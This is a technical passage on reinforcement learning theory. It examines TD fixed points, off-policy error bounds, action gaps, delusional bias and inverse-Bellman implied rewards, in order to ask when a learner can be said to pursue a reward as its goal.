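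A bounded region is not specific enough to be a goal. The constant in Liu and colleagues' theorem depends on the discount factor, the number of states and actions, the size of the features and the size of the largest reward. Changing the sign of every reward could make the best policy the worst, but it would not change the constant. Gordon's region contains the fixed point of every policy the learner could follow, including the worst. If the goal were to stay inside it, a learner that ended up with the worst policy would have succeeded.

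Boundedness is still useful to a designer, who can run the learner repeatedly. Mehta and Meyn recommend doing this, estimating the cost of each resulting policy and keeping the best. In their example with two solutions, this almost always finds the optimal policy, since about half the runs reach it. But the designer, rather than the learner, then selects for low cost by comparing the finished policies. The learner's update is equally stable at both solutions, so the low cost of the chosen policy is not evidence that the update seeks low cost.

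## Allowing for approximation error

A learner with fewer parameters than states usually can't represent the true value function, so its projected fixed point differs from it. The claim that such a learner aims at the true values is then at best approximately right. How much this matters depends on how far the fixed point can be from the true values, and on whether the difference changes what the learner does.

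### The projected Bellman equation

Suppose the estimates are a weighted sum of features, Φw, where Φ has one row of features for each state and w holds the parameters. The projected fixed point solves the projected Bellman equation:

Φw = Π(R + γPΦw)

R holds the expected rewards and P the transition probabilities, so the bracket is an ordinary Bellman step. Π projects the result back onto the family, with a chosen weight on each state.

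On the three-state ring, any set of estimates is a point in a space with one axis per state. If the learner uses a single parameter θ as its estimate for all three states, its estimates lie on the line where the three coordinates are equal. A Bellman step moves (θ, θ, θ) off this line to (0.9θ, 0.9θ, 1 + 0.9θ), and the projection drops a perpendicular back to the line. The weights stretch the axes before we drop the perpendicular, so the projected estimate is closer to the targets of heavily weighted states.

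At the fixed point, the Bellman step moves the estimates at right angles to the line, and the projection returns them to their starting point. Bhandari and colleagues express this as a condition on the Bellman error, which is the change that one Bellman step makes to each estimate. The condition is that, for every feature, the weighted sum of the errors times the feature is zero. In the ring, this means the average error is zero. With equal weights, θ is 3.33 and the three errors are −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67.

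If state 3 has weight p, the projected equation is θ = 0.9θ + p, so θ = 10p. A learner following the ring visits each state a third of the time, so θ is 3.33, the average of the true values. If the learner instead replays stored transitions and draws the one out of state 3 eight times in ten, the fixed point is 8. If it draws that transition one time in ten, the fixed point is 1. The learner converges in all three cases, and the reward and the ring are the same.

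The true values all lie between 2.99 and 3.69, so no weighted average of them could be 8. The fixed point can be 8 because the learner averages one-step targets rather than true values, and each target includes the learner's own inflated estimate. With an estimate of 3.33, a program choosing between entering the ring and taking a single payment of 5 would correctly take the payment, but with an estimate of 8 it would enter the ring by mistake.

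Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, shows that the fixed point is also a projection of the true values onto the family, but along a slanted direction instead of a perpendicular one. The slant depends on the weights, the discount factor and the transitions. If the true values belong to the family, every weighting that gives a unique solution gives the correct one. That is why the fixed point in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example was zero with both equal and on-policy weights.

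### Error bounds for on-policy learning

If a policy is fixed and each state's weight is how often that policy visits it, the fixed point can't be arbitrarily far from the true values. Let "best" be the smallest root-mean-square error of any estimates in the family, and "error" the root-mean-square error of the projected fixed point, both with these weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that

error ≤ best / (1 − γ)

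and Bhandari and colleagues give a sharper version:

error ≤ best / √(1 − γ²)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first bound is 100 times the best possible error and the second about 7.1 times.

The proof is short. When the weights are on-policy, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so a Bellman step brings any two sets of estimates closer by a factor of γ in this weighted distance. A perpendicular projection never moves them further apart. The distance between the fixed point and the best fit is therefore at most γ times the error. The true values, the best fit and the fixed point form a right-angled triangle, so

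error² ≤ best² + γ² error²

and rearranging gives the sharper bound. Adding the lengths of the two sides, instead of their squares, gives the looser one.

These bounds are worst cases. In the ring with one shared estimate, for example, the on-policy fixed point is the best fit. But the bounds are multiples of the best possible error, which is usually unknown, and if the features are poor, 7.1 times that error may still be large. The bounds also apply to an average over states, so a state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps can have an error 100 times the root-mean-square error. Such states often follow actions that the policy seldom takes.

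### Why the bounds fail off-policy

With other weights, a Bellman step can increase the weighted distance between two tables of estimates. Suppose state 2 of the ring has weight 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and two tables differ by 1 in state 3 only. Their weighted distance is √0.1, or 0.32. After a Bellman step they differ by 0.9 in state 2 only, and the distance is 0.9 × √0.8, or 0.80. The step still shrinks the largest difference, but the projection may increase it, because the projection is only guaranteed not to increase the weighted distance. Scherrer traces the instability of TD to this mismatch between two ways of measuring distance.

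Kolter, in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, gives an example in which the features are almost perfect. There are two states, each of which leads to either state with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.99, and the rewards make the true values 1 and 1.05. The learner multiplies its one parameter by 1 for the first state and by 1.051 for the second, so a parameter of 1 is wrong by only 0.001. Solving the projected equation for different weights gives:

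| Weight on the first state | Estimate for the first state | Estimate for the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (on-policy) | 0.998 | 1.049 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 0.71 | 3.68 | 3.86 |
| 0.711 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

The learner converges to its fixed point in every row. At a weight slightly above 0.711, the equation has no solution, and at 0.712 the fixed point is about −5.3 and the learner moves away from it. Kolter concludes that convergence alone does not make an off-policy algorithm good, since the algorithm may converge to an arbitrarily poor answer.

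Some off-policy learners do have guarantees. Kolter proves one for any weighting under which averaging over next states and then projecting never increases the size of a set of estimates in the family. The bound grows as the weights move away from the on-policy ones, and even with on-policy weights it is 199 times the best possible error at a discount factor of 0.99. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) gives another conditional bound, which is smallest for on-policy weights, and confirms that no general one exists. *Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* (2015) analyses a modified algorithm, emphatic TD, which changes each state's weight so that the projected Bellman step is a contraction again. Its error bounds hold for any pair of training policy and evaluated policy, but they do not apply to an ordinary off-policy learner, because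 a learner with different weights generally has a different fixed point.

Convergence results are easier to obtain. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025), for instance, gives conditions under which ordinary off-policy TD converges on reversible processes. In experiments, Patterson and colleagues found that emphatic weights can considerably improve the solution, but they consider how much the weighting matters in practice to be an open question.

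### From wrong values to lost reward

All these bounds concern predictions. To find out what wrong predictions cost a learner that acts on them, suppose that every entry in a table of Q estimates is within e of Q*. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the greedy policy loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)

of discounted reward from any state. With e at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 20.

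To see why, take the state where the greedy policy loses the most, and call that loss L. The greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the best action's. Since each estimate is off by at most e, its true value is at most 2e lower. At the next state, the policy loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2e + γL, which gives the bound.

An example with a single state shows that the loss can be this large. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0.8, and both lead back to the same state. The actions' optimal values are 100 and 99.8. If the learner estimates both at 99.9, each estimate is wrong by 0.1, about a tenth of one per cent. But a learner that breaks the tie in favour of the second action receives 80 instead of 100, because it loses 0.2 in reward at every step.

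Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward without coming close to succeeding. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal on the hundredth step, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, that reward is worth about 0.00003, so a policy that never heads for the goal loses almost nothing in discounted reward, even though it fails the task completely.

The on-policy bounds can't supply the e in this formula, because they limit only the average error under one policy, and the formula needs a limit on the error for every state and action. Singh and Yee say there were few theoretical guarantees that a learner would obtain good approximations. They show only that the behaviour can't be very bad if the values are nearly right everywhere.

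### When wrong values give the right actions

In the single-state example, the two optimal values differ by 0.2, exactly twice the error. If the second action gave a reward of 0.79, they would differ by 0.21, and no errors of 0.1 or less could make the second action look as good as the first, so the greedy policy would lose nothing.

The action gap is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state. If the error in every estimate is less than half the gap in its state, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. In the ring with a waiting action that gives a reward of 0.2, the value of going is about 0.099 higher than the value of waiting, so errors of up to 0.049 don't change the policy. Larger errors don't change it either if they leave the order of the actions the same. For example, adding 1,000 to the estimates for both actions would make them very inaccurate,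 but the learner would still go.

In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand uses the gap to explain why learners often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still poor. Farahmand repeatedly applied the Bellman operator on a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. After k steps, the largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, and the lost reward roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 steps reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

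Farahmand's theorem generalizes this to problems with two actions. Suppose the proportion of states with a gap between zero and t is at most a constant times t^ζ, weighting states by how often the optimal policy visits them. Then the lost reward is at most a constant times the largest error raised to the power 1 + ζ. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. States where the actions are tied don't matter, since either action is optimal. A second version of the theorem uses an average error instead of the largest, but its constant can be infinite if some policy leads to states that the optimal policy never visits.

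An ascription can therefore hold for a learner's behaviour even when it fails for its values. Lim and Lee's learner had estimates with the wrong sign but in the right order. Even Kolter's learner, with estimates ten times too high, ranks the two states correctly. Such learners' estimates do not approximate the true values, but it may be exactly true that their greedy policies earn the most reward.

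The gap is a property of Q*, so we can't measure it without already knowing Q*. In the task with a distant goal, the gap near the start is a small fraction of 0.00003, so tiny errors there could determine whether the learner ever heads for the goal.

### Combining choices that no policy can make

The errors discussed so far come from estimates that miss their targets. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier describe a problem with the targets themselves. Q-learning's target takes the maximum over the next actions separately in each state, but with a restricted family, there may be no parameter setting whose greedy policy makes all of those choices together. Lu and colleagues call the resulting error delusional bias.

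Their example has four states in a row. In each state the learner can continue to the next one or stop. Stopping ends the episode, except that in state 1 it leads to state 4 with probability 0.1. Stopping in state 1 pays 0.3, continuing from state 4 pays 2 and ends the episode, and nothing else pays. There is no discounting. The learner has two parameters, x and y, which give these estimates:

| State | Stop | Continue |
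|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The best policy continues everywhere and earns 2, but this learner can't represent it, because continuing from state 2 requires x to be positive and continuing from state 3 requires x to be negative. The best policy the learner can represent stops in state 1 and continues from state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.5. Setting x to −2 and y to 0.5 produces this policy.

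Q-learning doesn't find this policy. If the training policy takes each action half the time, the parameters settle at about −0.235 for x and 0.279 for y. Since 0.279 is higher than 0.235, the learner stops in state 4 as well as state 1 and earns only 0.3.

The conflict comes from the update for continuing from state 2. While x is negative, continuing looks best in state 3, so the target for state 2 is −x, a positive number. Raising the estimate 0.8x towards that target pushes x up towards zero, which lowers −x. But the learner continues from state 4 only if −x is high enough. The update therefore makes a useful estimate worse to fit a value that depends on continuing from both states 2 and 3, which no policy in the family does. If we leave out this update, x settles at about −0.43 and y at about 0.29, and the learner continues from state 4 and earns 0.5.

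Lu and colleagues distinguish this from approximation error, because the family contains the better policy and Q-learning fails to find it. They add that a more expressive network doesn't solve the problem. A table would remove the conflict in a problem with four states, but they argue that any network of fixed size has some set of choices that it can't make together, and a large enough problem may involve such a set. To fix this, they store with each value the parameter settings that would justify it, and discard combinations that no setting allows. They prove that value iteration with this bookkeeping finds the best policy in the family. *ConQUR* (2020) addresses the same problem for deep Q-learning.

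With delusional bias, a learner that can't represent the optimal policy may not aim at the best policy it can represent, so a defender of fixed-point ascription can't fall back on that description. It is false in the four-state example, although the learner converges. Lu and colleagues also give an example in which training with a discount factor of 0 produces a better policy than training with a discount factor of 1, even when we judge both policies without discounting. In that case, the discount factor in the learner's equation is a poor guide to how much weight its behaviour gives to later rewards.

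### What "approximately" has to rule out

"It aims at the optimum, approximately" is a substantial claim if we can say beforehand how far from the optimum the learner may settle. For a learner that evaluates a fixed policy on-policy, with features that fit the true values to within 0.01, the claim rules out an average error above 0.071 at a discount factor of 0.99. For a greedy learner whose errors are below half the action gap everywhere, the claim rules out every suboptimal action, and only the estimates are approximate. For Kolter's off-policy learner, the claim rules out nothing until we specify the weights, because the same reward and features are compatible with estimates of 1 and of 10.5. Calling 10.5 an approximation of 1 would make the claim impossible to refute.

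A poor fixed point can be described more informatively as the exact solution of a simplified model. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves this for the projected fixed point of a fixed policy. The model predicts the next features and the reward as accurately as a weighted sum of the present features can. In the ring with one shared estimate, the features never change, so the model predicts the same reward at every step. If the learner draws the rewarded transition eight times in ten, that reward is 0.8, and the discounted sum of an endless series of such rewards is exactly 8.

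A simplified model can still give correct values. Parr and colleagues point out that if the only feature is the true value function, the model may predict both the reward and the next feature badly, but the two errors cancel and the fixed point is correct.

In general, though, the reward affects the fixed point only through its projection onto the features. If a learner has a million states and a hundred features, its fixed point depends on only a hundred weighted sums of the rewards. In the ring with equal weights and one shared estimate, only the average reward matters, so we could move the reward from state 3 to state 1 and the fixed point would still be 3.33. If leaving state 3 gave a reward of 1 and leaving state 1 gave a reward of −1, the fixed point would be zero, the same as with no rewards, although the true values of states 1, 2 and 3 would be about −0.70, 0.33 and 0.37. The learner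 fails the retargeting test for such changes, because the fixed point doesn't change with the reward.

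## Telling a mistaken learner from one with a different goal

Training usually stops before a learner reaches its fixed point. Its estimates are then wrong even if it has a lookup table that could hold the right ones. We can describe such a learner either as pursuing the training reward with wrong estimates or as pursuing a different reward for which its estimates are right.

### The reward that makes any estimates right

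Suppose a learner starts each episode in state A. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right gives no reward and leads to state B, and leaving B ends the episode with a reward of 2. The discount factor is 0.9, so going right is worth 1.8 and the best policy goes right.

A Q-learner with a step size of 0.5 starts with every estimate at zero. After ten trips to the left, its estimate for left is within 0.001 of 1. Its first trip to the right raises only the estimate for B, to 1. The second raises the estimate for right to 0.45 and the estimate for B to 1.5. On the third trip, the estimate for right rises to 0.9, and training stops before the learner leaves B. The estimate for left is still higher, so the greedy policy goes left.

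To find a reward for which these estimates are right, we rearrange the Bellman optimality equation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

This is the implied reward, and calculating it is called the inverse Bellman step. For going right, it is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.5, or −0.45. The other two moves end the episode, so their implied rewards equal their estimates.

| Move | Training reward | Correct value | Learner's estimate | Implied reward |
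|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from A | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Leaving B | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If we put the implied rewards back into the Bellman optimality equation, the learner's estimates solve it exactly. The same is true of any table of values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a discounted process, each expected reward function has exactly one table of optimal values, and each table has exactly one reward function. A table of zeros, before any training, is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, and a table of random numbers is optimal for some reward too. So we can't treat the fact that a learner's estimates are right for its implied reward as evidence of a goal.

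The implied reward is the training reward minus the change that one Bellman step would make to the estimate. Here a Bellman step would raise the estimate for right by 0.45 and the estimate for B by 0.5, so the implied rewards are lower than the training rewards by those amounts. We can describe these differences as signs of error or as a difference in goals, but we can't tell from the table which description is correct.

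A third description keeps the training reward but gives the learner wrong beliefs about its environment. The estimates above would be correct if going right reached B only two times in three, leaving B gave a reward of 2 only three times in four, and the episode otherwise ended with no reward. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract such beliefs from trained agents by holding the reward fixed and solving for the transition probabilities. They prove that only one set of probabilities fits the estimates for a rich enough set of rewards, though many may fit the estimates for a single reward. In a four-room maze, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, and 20 were enough when the maze sometimes teleported the agent. The description based on wrong beliefs can be tested because the same beliefs have to explain the estimates for every reward.

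### Why behaviour and simplicity don't decide

If we see only what the learner does, there are even more possibilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Given a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy. The learner that goes left might be maximising one reward or minimising its opposite.

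Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pairs of planner and reward include useless ones, such as a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of about the same complexity with the opposite goal. They conclude that we need assumptions about the agent that we can't get by observing it.

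Their observer knows only the policy and the environment. With a TD learner, we also know the update rule and can keep running it. This favors the training-reward description, because we can write down in advance where the estimates should go. We can't write down the implied reward until we have the finished table, so it fails the specification test for calling a resting point a goal.

### Comparing the learner with one whose rewards are capped

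Some learners have a goal other than the one their designers intended. Suppose a programmer caps every reward at 1 before the update uses it. Leaving B then counts as 1, and the estimates settle at 1 for left, 0.9 for right and 1 for B. The implied rewards are 1, 0 and 1, which match the capped rewards. This learner also goes left, and it has the same estimate for going right as the unfinished learner. Five tests can help tell the two learners apart.

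One test is to continue training and watch which way the estimates change. The capped learner's estimates stay where they are. When the unfinished learner leaves B, its estimate for B rises to 1.75. On its next trip to the right, its estimate for right rises to 1.24, and the greedy policy switches. If its implied reward had been the goal of learning, the table would already have been at its fixed point and would not have moved. Because the implied reward changes with the table, treating it as the goal would mean that the learner acquired a new goal after each of these updates.

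A single estimate can mislead us because each update moves it towards its current target instead of its final value. If the estimates for right and B had both been 1.5, the estimate for right would first have fallen towards 1.35, though its correct value is 1.8. It is better to follow the whole table over many updates. The unfinished learner also has to keep exploring, or it will look just like the capped learner.

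Other researchers have used change over time to infer an unknown reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for a reward that explains each update of a learner's policy, not just its final policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a learner's actions alone. If we know only that the learner's average shortfall in reward shrinks to zero, we can predict good actions but can't, in general, recover the sizes of the rewards. A learner in A may end up going right nearly every time whether B gives a reward of 2 or 20. If the learner keeps choosing at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on its estimates, the frequencies of its actions carry more information. With a softmax policy at a temperature of 1, it would go right about 69 per cent of the time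 if B gave a reward of 2 and 85 per cent if B gave 3.

Repeating the training with other starting estimates and random seeds can help tell a mistaken learner from one with a different goal, because an unfinished learner's errors depend on where it started. If every estimate begins at 3 instead of zero, the same trips leave the learner with about 1 for left, 2.29 for right and 2.25 for B. It goes right, and its implied rewards for going right and leaving B are 0.26 and 2.25, both above the training rewards instead of below them. It would be odd to ascribe different goals to two copies of one program just because they began with different guesses. The capped learner's estimates approach 1, 0.9 and 1 from either start. Changing only the seed is a weaker test, because learners that all start at zero tend to have errors in the same direction.

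**One test is to disturb the estimates and see whether they return.** If we set the unfinished learner's table to the correct values and then lower the estimate for right to 0.9, further training brings it back to 1.8. The capped learner returns to 0.9. A learner may also return to a wrong table even though nobody has altered its rewards. Young and Sutton's worst-case learner, which shares estimates between states, goes back to the worse path even if it starts on the better one. More training would not correct it, but its implied reward doesn't describe its goal well either, because that reward would change if the designer grouped the states differently. The projected fixed-point equation describes the goal better because it includes the grouping.

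We can compare the two learners by changing the reward, first with learning on and then with learning off. Suppose B now gives a reward of 3. With learning on, the unfinished learner's estimate for right moves toward 2.7, while the capped learner's stays at 0.9. If we instead lower the reward for left to 0.8, the capped learner switches to going right. So the capped learner responds to rewards, but only to differences below the cap.

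With learning off, both learners keep going left whatever the rewards are, like the frozen copy on the three-state ring. This part of the test therefore doesn't favour either description of the unfinished learner, but it does show that neither reward guides the frozen policy when circumstances change. Suppose the learner can now collect B's reward twice before the episode ends. An agent that maximised the implied reward would value going right at −0.45 + 0.9 × 2.85, or about 2.1, and would go right, whereas the frozen policy still goes left.

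A neural network might respond to information about the reward in its input, such as a sign in A that shows how much reward B gives. We can then change the input and see how the estimates change. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes such an experiment on an agent in a game of gathering and crafting. Small changes to the observed state showed that the agent's value estimates reflected when it could collect a diamond and how food and water affected its health. The estimates also depended heavily on the tools and materials it was carrying, apparently because these indicate how much of the game's limited reward it has already collected. Adding a tool could therefore lower an estimate because the agent has learned that less reward is left, and we might mistake this for a dislike of tools.

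**One test is to measure the Bellman error on fresh transitions**, which are ones the learner did not train on. For the unfinished learner, the errors are 0 for left, 0.45 for right and 0.5 for B. For the capped learner, they are 0, 0 and 1 with the original rewards, and all 0 with the capped ones. A large error shows that the table doesn't solve the equation for the reward we used, but a small error is much harder to interpret.

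### How a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compare the Bellman error with the value error, which is the distance between an estimate and the true value. They consider learners that evaluate a fixed policy. For each state and action,

Bellman error = value error − γ × expected value error at the next step

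If neighbouring estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99, or 1. A table whose errors are +1 or −1 at random, so that they average out over the next states, also has a Bellman error of about 1. At this discount factor, a table with an average Bellman error of 1 can have an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

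A learner whose value estimates are far too high may still have almost the right goal. If every estimate is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the implied reward is too high by 1 at every step. In a process that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best.

Fresh data help only if they cover the states that matter. If our fresh transitions include both moves from A but not the move out of B, the capped learner's table has no Bellman error, even with the original rewards. Its estimate for right agrees with its estimate for B, and we have no data to show that the estimate for B is wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever a relevant transition is missing, infinitely many wrong tables satisfy the Bellman equation on the data.

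Their experiments compared three ways of learning values on five simulated robots: Bellman residual minimisation, which reduces the squared Bellman error directly; fitted Q-evaluation, which treats its target as a constant, as deep Q-learning does; and Monte Carlo learning. Even when a million training transitions came from the policy under evaluation, Bellman residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and typically the highest value error. In a smaller test with one run of the HalfCheetah robot, it had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.4, compared with 2.76 and 2.75 for Monte Carlo learning.

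The contrast was sharper off-policy. With the noisiest HalfCheetah data, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, but its value error was half the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 144 but only half the direct method's value error. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared runs of a single algorithm on data from the evaluated policy, the two errors usually rose and fell together, so the Bellman error was more informative.

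Running the policy and adding up the discounted rewards checks the values directly, which is safer. In the two-state example, one trip to the right gives 1.8, so an estimate of 0.9 is too low.

### Recovering rewards from demonstrations

The inverse Bellman step can also be used to infer what reward an expert might be pursuing. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) fit a Q function to an expert's demonstrations and then calculate the reward it implies. They replace the maximum with a smooth version, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the estimates, which suits an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions. On standard tasks, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

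Even good demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. If we raise or lower every estimate in a state by the same amount, the agent's choices stay the same but the implied rewards change. In the two-state example, B has only one action, so lowering its estimate from 1.5 to 1 changes no choice. But it changes the implied reward for going right from −0.45 to 0, and the implied reward for leaving B from 1.5 to 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains that Garg and colleagues' method does not identify a unique reward without an extra condition, such as already knowing the reward for one action in every state.

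Bajgar and colleagues respond by inferring a probability distribution over Q functions, which the inverse step converts into a distribution over rewards. Policies based on these distributions did well in grid mazes, a simulated moon landing, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games. The distribution over rewards shows how much uncertainty remains about which reward best explains an expert's choices. We can't use it to tell whether the expert's own values were mistaken, because Bajgar and colleagues assume that the expert chooses according to the optimal values, with some noise.

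### Recovering rewards from language models

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the logits as Q estimates. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and there is no discounting. They apply the inverse step with the smooth maximum to get a reward for each token. They justify this by proving that ordinary next-token training also solves a version of the problem that Garg and colleagues pose.

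The result doesn't show that a model pursues the recovered reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) includes a more general proposition, that any language model is an optimal Q function of this smooth kind "under some reward". This holds even for a badly trained model, just as any table in the two-state example is optimal for its implied reward. Next-token training also doesn't determine the overall level of the logits in each context, whereas the Q-learner's training rewards do determine the correct estimate for B. Li, Xu and colleagues add up the token rewards over a whole response, which cancels the undetermined levels except for one that depends only on the prompt. The total therefore ranks responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model.

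This ranking can still be useful. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses in which one is better, the recovered reward picked the better response 70.2 per cent of the time. The best of four reward models that other developers had trained for the purpose scored 70.1 per cent. The recovered reward scored 84.7 per cent on chat but only 53.2 per cent on code, where guessing would give 50. Its preferences also depended on the instructions in the prompt, so one set of logits doesn't give the model one fixed goal. On pairs of academic responses, it agreed with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time with an academic prompt and 30 per cent with an entertainment prompt.

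Li, Xu and colleagues then trained a mathematics model on its own recovered reward, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The model could still improve on that reward because it had been optimal only with the bonus for varied choices. Without the bonus, the best policy is to give the response to which the original model assigns the highest probability. They argue that repeating the process would achieve nothing, because the improved policy is already optimal for the reward that would be recovered from it.

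Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use two stages of training instead of one. They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through. Their reward for a token is its log probability under the finished model minus its log probability under the halfway copy, so a token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. After further training on this reward, the models' responses beat those of the fine-tuned originals in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons on three benchmarks, as judged by another language model.

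Using only the finished model's probabilities, without the halfway copy, lowered the win rate to between 40 and 51 per cent. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability of a response, so that reward favours short answers. The comparison with an earlier copy works better because it shows which way training was changing the model, which the first of the five tests also checks in a Q-learner.

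## Actor-critic learners

The learners so far store only value estimates and use them to choose actions. An actor-critic learner also stores a policy with its own parameters. Its critic estimates the current policy's values by TD learning, and its actor adjusts the policy in the direction that should raise the expected reward if the critic's estimates are right. The two have separate updates, so it isn't obvious whether the learner has one goal or two.

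### The two updates

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the actor takes action a in state s, and let θ be the actor's parameters. The critic updates its estimates of Q as Sarsa does. If the learner takes action a in state s after t steps of an episode, the actor makes this update:

θ ← θ + βγᵗ Q(s, a) ∇ln π(a | s)

Here β is a step size, and ∇ln π(a | s) is the direction in which changing θ raises the probability of action a fastest. The actor makes actions with higher estimated values more probable. Because ∇ln π is ∇π divided by π, each update is smaller for a common action, which corrects for the actor taking that action more often.

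The actor's update comes from the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove for both discounted and average reward. Let J be the expected discounted reward from the start of an episode. Then

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Here Q^π is the true action-value function of the current policy, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. To derive this, we differentiate the value of the starting state, which is the sum of π(a | s) Q^π(s, a) over the actions. The derivative is the effect of changing the action probabilities in this state with everything later held fixed, plus the discounted effect of the change in policy on the value of the next state. The second part splits in the same way, and repeating this for each later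 state gives the theorem.

Changing the policy also changes which states the learner visits, but the formula contains no derivative of d(s). The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from the states it visits, without knowing how its visits would change. If the critic's values are exactly right, the actor's expected update over an episode is β∇J. The actor then performs gradient ascent on J in expectation, so loss-based ascription gives it the goal of maximising expected reward. A real actor has to use the critic's estimates of Q^π, which may be wrong.

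A critic's error doesn't change the expected update if it adds the same number to the values of all the actions in a state, because the actions' probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Many learners use this fact to reduce noise by subtracting an estimate of the state's value from each action's value. The difference is the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average in that state.

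### A gradual actor in the five-state examples

Errors in the difference between two actions' values can do harm, as in Young and Sutton's three examples, where pairs of states share an estimate. The total reward is 2 for going right and 0 for going left, so if ρ is the probability of going right, the expected total reward is J = 2ρ. Suppose the actor has one parameter, θ, and ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The true gradient of J is then 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is always positive, so an actor with exact values would go right more and more often.

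Suppose the actor uses the critic's estimates for the next states, B and C, and the critic learns so fast that its estimates always fit the current policy. The actor's expected update is then ρ(1 − ρ) times the difference between the estimated values of going right and going left (right minus left). The true difference is 2 in every example, but the critic's estimates give a different number.

| Example | Estimated difference | Where ρ goes | Reward per episode |
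|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 1 − 2ρ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two fixed points | 4ρ − 1 | 0 from below 1/4, 1 from above | 0 or 2 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Young and Sutton ran two actor-critic learners 30 times on each example, one with a Monte Carlo critic and one with a TD(0) critic. In the oscillating example, both settled on a mixed policy with nearly equal estimates. In the worst-case example, both consistently settled on the worse policy. In the remaining example, which has two fixed points, each learner reached one fixed point in some runs and the other in others, though some runs with the TD critic seemed to settle at neither. Updating the actor gradually therefore stops the endless switching between policies, but the learner can still settle on a poor one. A policy gradient learner that uses the actual rewards and no critic avoids these problems because its expected update is the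 true gradient, though it may still learn slowly or stop at a local optimum.

The actor does not respond to some changes in reward. Each path gives two rewards after the unrewarded move out of A. The estimated difference is ρ times the first reward on the right-hand path, minus (1 − ρ) times the first reward on the left-hand path. The second rewards cancel because each adds the same amount to both estimates. In the worst-case example, if we raised the second reward on the right from 3 to 1,000, the actor would still learn to go left. It fails the retargeting test for that reward, although the critic's estimates do change.

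In these examples the actor climbs a function, since any smooth update of a single parameter is the derivative of some function. The functions are ρ − ρ², 2ρ² − ρ and −ρ. The last is the expected reward multiplied by −1/2, so under loss-based ascription the worst-case learner would have the goal of earning as little as possible. But we can write these functions down only after working out the critic's fixed point for every policy.

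### When an inaccurate critic gives the right gradient

Sutton and colleagues describe a critic that gives the actor the exact gradient even if the critic's estimates are wrong. Each estimate is a weighted sum of features that are "compatible" with the policy, meaning that they are the components of ∇ln π(a | s), one for each of the actor's parameters. If the weights minimise the squared error under the current policy, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every feature. The actor's update multiplies the critic's estimate by these same features, so the error has no effect on the expected update.

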